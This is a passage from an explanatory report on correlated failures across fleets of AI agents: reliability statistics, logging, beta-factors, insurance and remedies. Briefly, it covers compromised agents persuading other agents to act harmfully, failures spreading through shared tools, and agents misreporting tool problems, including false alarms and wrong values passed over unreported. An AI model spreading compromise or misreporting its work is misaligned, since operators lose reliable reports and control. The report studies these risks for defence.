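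Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software in aircraft and power stations. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run without failure for some period should give it only an even chance of running that long again. After t₀ days without failure, the chance of a further t days without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a year without failure, the chance that the shock will come within the next 30 days is therefore about 8%. Even with the favourable assumption of a constant failure rate, the evidence falls several orders of magnitude short of what such systems require. Their example of a product that had proved itself in very many copies was the American Bell system's telephone switches, which had reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

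The calculation also requires the system to stay the same throughout the period. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this as one reason why the classical formulas do not carry over to AI agents, whose tasks and surroundings keep changing. Users may not notice a change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same prediction task for 18 months. GPT-4o's error moved by up to 43% from its average, which the study traces to a switch to a new version one day in November 2024. If an operator's model changes every two months, any one version can have a clean record of at most about 60 days, which rules out only a daily chance of a shock above about 5%. Experience with earlier versions helps only with shocks that would have hit them too, such as a power cut, and not with a fault in the new weights.

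More copies make some shocks easier to detect. If the trigger is a rare kind of request, a busier fleet receives one sooner, and testers can look for it deliberately. If the operator runs ten regions with separate servers, one year provides ten regional years in which a local fault could have appeared, but only 365 days for a fault in something all ten regions use. Companies could also pool their records. Ten similar operators with one clean year each have 3,650 days between them, enough to put the average daily chance of a shock below 0.1%, provided that shocks would hit them separately, unlike an outage at a provider they all use.

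### Who holds the records?

Each test needs particular records, and different parties hold them.

| Claim to test | Records needed | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on one input are independent | Repeated runs with exact input, settings, time and outcome | Anyone with access to the model |
| Failures do not cluster by operator or day | Outcome, task type, customer, conversation and time of every request, including successes | Each operator for its own requests |
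| Failures do not cluster by server | Server, batch and routing of every request | The provider or cloud company |
| Training runs fail differently | Test results for several retrained models | The developer |
| No unseen shock | Every day of operation, including uneventful ones, and the date of every change | Scattered among providers, operators and suppliers |

Zhao recommends keeping the order of messages, the points where the system starts afresh, and identifiers for users, incidents and services, as far as privacy allows. The log should also record which judge marked an answer as a failure. If a company replaces the program that marks answers, recorded failures may jump across all operators at once, just as they would if the model had deteriorated.

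An agent's own error reports are a poor substitute for an independent check. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke the tools that agents were using in 1,920 runs. The agents treated an error message from a tool as a problem 91% of the time, and a plausible but wrong value 59% of the time. They also reported problems in 27% of the runs in which no tool had been broken. A wrong price in a shared database could therefore mislead thousands of agents that never report a problem. Kraishan also found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time, so an operator who compares runs with and without a suspected shared fault first needs to know how much fault-free runs differ from each other. Against that baseline, only removing a tool clearly reduced success.

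*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, collected at workshops held by NIST. The obstacles it lists include the difficulty of keeping logs across systems spread over many machines, and a lack of shared information about incidents and model components. This lack of shared information is a particular problem for studying joint failures, because the operator may learn that a refund went to the wrong person, while the provider knows which server and version produced the answer. If the operator stores the provider's identifier for each request with the outcome, it can later send the provider a list of failed and successful requests to match against servers and versions, without sharing the conversations.

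## How is simultaneous failure planned for when its correlation is unknown?

If an operator's logs contain no day when every copy failed, the operator can't estimate the correlation that such a day would reveal, but still has to decide how much money, staff and spare capacity to keep. Economists, safety engineers and insurers have methods for this. They assume that something hits many copies at once, then ask how often it might happen and what it would cost.

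### A loss that does not shrink as the fleet grows

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work this out for fleets of AI agents. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but they write in a personal capacity. In their model, a shock that hits every agent arrives with probability p and costs each agent an amount M. Each agent also has ordinary losses, which are independent of the other agents' losses. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and τ sets how bad those cases are, so τ = 99% means the worst 1%. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent tends to

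M × p / (1 − τ) + ordinary loss rate

as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ.

Suppose a shock makes every agent fail (M = 1) on one day in 1,000, and 1% of agents fail every day for ordinary reasons. In 100,000 days, about 100 of the worst 1,000 are shock days. The whole fleet fails on those days, and 1% of it fails on the rest. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of days, is therefore about 11%, although the expected loss over all days is only 1.1%.

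| Number of agents | Expected shortfall without shocks | Expected shortfall with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 14.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| No limit | 1.0% | 11.0% |

Adding agents removes nearly all of the risk from ordinary failures and none of the risk from the shock.

The formula doesn't need the correlation, but it does need p, the chance of a shock, which is just as hard to find. After one year without a shock, an operator can't rule out a daily chance of 0.8%, which gives a shortfall of 81%, or a chance of zero, which gives 1%. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and note that a fleet may see one fleet-wide event or none in its entire history. They recommend assuming values and checking how much the answer changes. In their own example, a shock has a 3% chance and the shortfall covers the worst 5% of cases. The shortfall is then 0.75 times the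 size of the shock, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real fleets suffer shocks.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that running a different model in every agent may not be enough to prevent simultaneous failure. If agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, their losses rise together even though they share no model. In one example, the weight that each agent gives to the others' average behaviour rises from 10% to 60% in a bad state that occurs 3% of the time. The shortfall is 0.29 and the expected loss is 0.17. Nagaraj and Lee call the increase in copying under stress a conjecture, and nobody has tested it. In an experiment they cite, language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people, so models seem to copy less than people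 do in calm conditions.

### When does a failure spread?

For failures that pass from agent to agent, the important number is how many others each failed agent infects on average. If every agent can reach ten others and a failure passes along each connection with probability 5%, that number is 0.5. The first failure then leads to an average of two failed agents in total, including itself. At 0.9 the average is ten. Above 1, an outbreak may still die out early, but if it takes hold it reaches a share S of the whole fleet, given by

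S = 1 − e^(−RS)

where R is the number of agents that each failed agent infects.

| R | Share of the fleet reached if the outbreak takes hold |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

If R is 2, dividing the fleet into 16 groups with no contact between them limits an outbreak to 5% of the fleet, provided it starts in only one group. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group can still infect 80% of the fleet.

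A safety check can also miss one of the routes by which a failure spreads, which may include shared passwords and tools, or a compromised agent persuading another to do something harmful. If each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through the tools and 0.4 through persuasion, R is 1.2 and the failure can spread widely, although an audit of the tools alone would have suggested that the fleet was safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent then spreads the failure by both routes. If it can only persuade others, R stays below 1.

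The calculation treats connections as random, but real fleets often have a coordinator that every other agent reads, and one failure there can reach everyone whatever the average. Operators can still test this threshold directly, unlike the chance of a shock, by planting a harmless message that asks each agent to pass it on and counting how many agents it reaches.

### The beta-factor

Safety engineers have a similar problem when they install two shutdown valves in case one sticks. Since the 1970s, first in nuclear power and later in other industries, they have used the *beta-factor* method. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables all the similar components, and β is the fraction in the second group. Suppose each valve has a 1% chance of being stuck when needed, and β is 10%. The chance that both are stuck is about 0.9% × 0.9% + 0.1%,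 or 0.108%, almost eleven times the 0.01% expected under independence. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the failure correlation, which is 0.099 in this example. Engineers take β from other systems instead of estimating it from their own.

Nuclear regulators pool failure records from many plants, and analysts often start from a β of about 10%. Elsewhere, many engineers use the checklist in the international standard IEC 61508-6, which has 37 questions in eight groups, according to Govardhan Rao and colleagues. The questions cover, for example, whether the components are physically separate and whether different people maintain them. The answers earn points, and the total determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for control logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

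Critics disagree about whether these values are too high or too low. Some in the railway industry say they are too cautious and lead companies to pay for unnecessary equipment. They also object that the points rest on judgement and give no credit for newer defences. The blog post *Typical Common Cause?* criticises the many engineers who simply enter 2%, and notes that *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, found surprisingly high values in field data. SINTEF drew on a project that reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from the oil and gas industry. Field records are better evidence than a checklist score, so the higher values deserve more weight, at least in that industry.

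Another objection is that the method assumes a shared cause disables every component. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* covers five alternatives, some of which give separate shares to causes that disable two, three or more components. The assumption matters far more for thousands of AI instances than for two valves, because a shared cause may affect only some of the instances. In 2025, for example, Anthropic misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour of one incident.

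Operators of AI fleets could use β to estimate the unknown chance of a shock, which is β times the failure rate. If 1% of instances fail on an average day, a β of 2% gives an expected shortfall of 3.0% at τ = 99%, and a β of 10% gives 10.9%. Choosing between an engineer's habitual value and a common nuclear one therefore changes the reserve more than threefold, and there are no pooled records of AI failures to base the choice on. An operator could estimate β by counting how many of its own failures had a cause that hit many instances together, but the count would leave out any shock that has not happened yet.

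### What insurers do about joint losses

Insurers have mostly responded by excluding joint losses or capping what they pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds no product that covers one AI provider's failure across many insured companies. It argues that customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover such a loss. The comparison uses insurers' public materials, including marketing, so it can't show what an insurer would pay on a particular claim.

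Insurance limits for AI errors are low compared with the possible losses. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while the largest AI companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

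*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls exclusions and low limits blunt but effective, and recommends that insurers exclude failures of AI providers for now. Three providers account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. But an exclusion works only if someone can show what caused the loss. If an assistant sends a wrong refund, the cause might be the provider's model or the retailer's settings, and without detailed logs the insurer and the customer can argue about it for years. Policies also have to define when similar errors count as one event. With a limit of $1 million per event, 500 wrong refunds of $10,000 each could lead to a payment of $1 million if they count as one event, or $5 million if they count separately.

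An exclusion also leaves the loss with the customers, who may be less able to bear it, and it protects insurers only in policies that mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it, so insurers may already have a joint exposure they haven't measured.

The evidence for a large joint loss comes mainly from opinions and scenarios, and AI is still a minor cause of insurance claims. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk and are only the tip of the iceberg* (2026) reports that AI would not be among the insurer Allianz Commercial's top 20 causes of loss, although it ranks second in Allianz's survey of business risks. Allianz argues that insurers often record AI losses under other headings, which is plausible but hard to check.

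Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found growth of 29.7% to 62.2% a year in four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns that the growth partly reflects more reporting and wider use of AI, and that the figures are not estimates of losses. They are not estimates of correlation either, because unrelated incidents can also become more frequent. Eling recommends narrow cover, cautious limits and prices based on scenarios.

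In a report, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that different AI systems can fail alike because they share data, designs or ways of making decisions. The link may become visible only later, when unrelated companies file similar claims. Zurich commissioned the report (Moneycab, *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*), which relies on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own managers (Teleborsa, *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*). Interviews can show what insurers worry about but not how often systems fail together. The warning is still credible, because Kim et al. and Kohli measured shared errors between models from different companies.

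Insurers can plan for simultaneous failure without knowing the correlation by calculating the loss in a chosen scenario. Suppose 400 of an insurer's 1,000 customers use the same AI provider, a quarter of those 400 have no working backup, and a week's failure costs each customer without one $2 million. The insurer would face claims of $200 million, or $400 million if half of the 400 had no working backup. This works because the calculation assumes that everyone without a backup loses at once, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort such events into six families for insurers. The most dramatic figure in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also comes from a scenario, in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage, insurers withdraw cover, and the resulting slowdown costs several trillion dollars.

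Each side in this debate has a commercial interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discloses that its lead author and two others work for a company that sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry call its warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Insurers that exclude AI from coverage benefit if people accept that the risk is uninsurable. The broker Marsh, which earns money by arranging cover, wrote to insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step".

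### What would show each method wrong?

| Method | Main assumption | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common-shock shortfall | The chance of a shock and the share of the fleet it hits | Shocks that come more often or hit a different share, though this may take years to see |
| Spread threshold | Agents connect at random and pass on failures at a steady rate | A planted harmless message that travels much further than predicted |
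| Beta-factor | Other systems' share of common-cause failures applies here, and each such cause disables everything | A review of failures that finds a different share, or many partial failures |
| Insurance scenario | The listed events are the ones that matter | A large joint loss from an event that is not on the list |
| Exclusions and limits | Insurers can prove what caused a loss | Court rulings that make them pay for losses they meant to exclude |

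*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* proposes a test of its argument. If a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market, the correlation problem would be smaller than insurers believe.

The spread threshold is the easiest to test, but it covers only failures that pass between agents. For failures with a shared cause, an operator can combine the other methods by taking the share of the fleet affected from a scenario, trying several values of β, and keeping reserves for the worst result it can afford to cover. The size of the reserve depends on money as well as risk, and the operator should publish the assumed values so that others can dispute them.

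### What do the remedies cost?

Staged updates give a new version to a small group first. If every shock came from a faulty update, and the operator always noticed the fault while only 10% of the fleet had it, the expected shortfall in the first example would fall from 11% to 2%. But the first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose it handles 2,000 tasks, and the fault doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If failures were independent, the fault would be obvious, since 40 failures are about 4.5 standard deviations above the usual 20. With a design effect of 5, the gap is only two standard deviations, and the operator could easily blame chance. Staging also delays security fixes for most of the fleet, so urgent fixes need a faster schedule. Staging does not protect against power cuts or attacks.

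Suppose separate versions are running, each has its own shock on one day in 1,000, and the versions never share a shock.

| Number of versions | Share of fleet lost in a shock | Days with a shock | Shortfall, worst 1% of days | Shortfall, worst 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 11% | about 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 11% | about 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 11% | about 11% |

Splitting the fleet between separate versions does not reduce losses over the worst 1% of days, because the smaller shocks come proportionally more often. It helps only in the most extreme cases. Separate versions are therefore worth paying for if losing the whole fleet once is much worse than losing half of it twice, as it would be for a hospital or a payment system.

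Using a second model has drawbacks beyond the price of its contract. If it fails on 2% of tasks instead of 1%, moving half the fleet to it raises the average daily failure rate by 0.5 percentage points. That is five times the 0.1 points the shock adds on average, so the operator accepts more failures overall to make the shock less concentrated. The two models will also share some shocks. Chang and colleagues found that most jailbreaks that broke one small model also broke a model retrained on the same text. If half of each model's shocks hit both, the shortfall over the worst 0.1% of days falls only to about 75%.

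A company that keeps a backup with another provider doesn't have to use a weaker model every day, but the backup has to be able to take the load. Suppose one provider has 40% of the traffic and two others have 30% each. If the first fails and its customers divide evenly between the others, each has to handle two-thirds more traffic. A single company's test of its own backup would not reveal this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes standard rerouting rules that spread such demand. Limiting contact between agents slows the spread of failures, but it can prevent useful cooperation, as Paliskara and colleagues found in their simulated clinic.

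Nagaraj and Lee show that checking afterwards doesn't reduce the loss from actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. To reduce it, the operator has to remove the agents' ability to act alone, or give it to fewer of them. If each of 10,000 agents needs two approvals a day and each approval takes a minute, the operator needs about 42 people working eight hours a day. All the agents then depend on those people, and an event that makes every agent ask at once will overwhelm them, as one did Waymo's remote workers in San Francisco.
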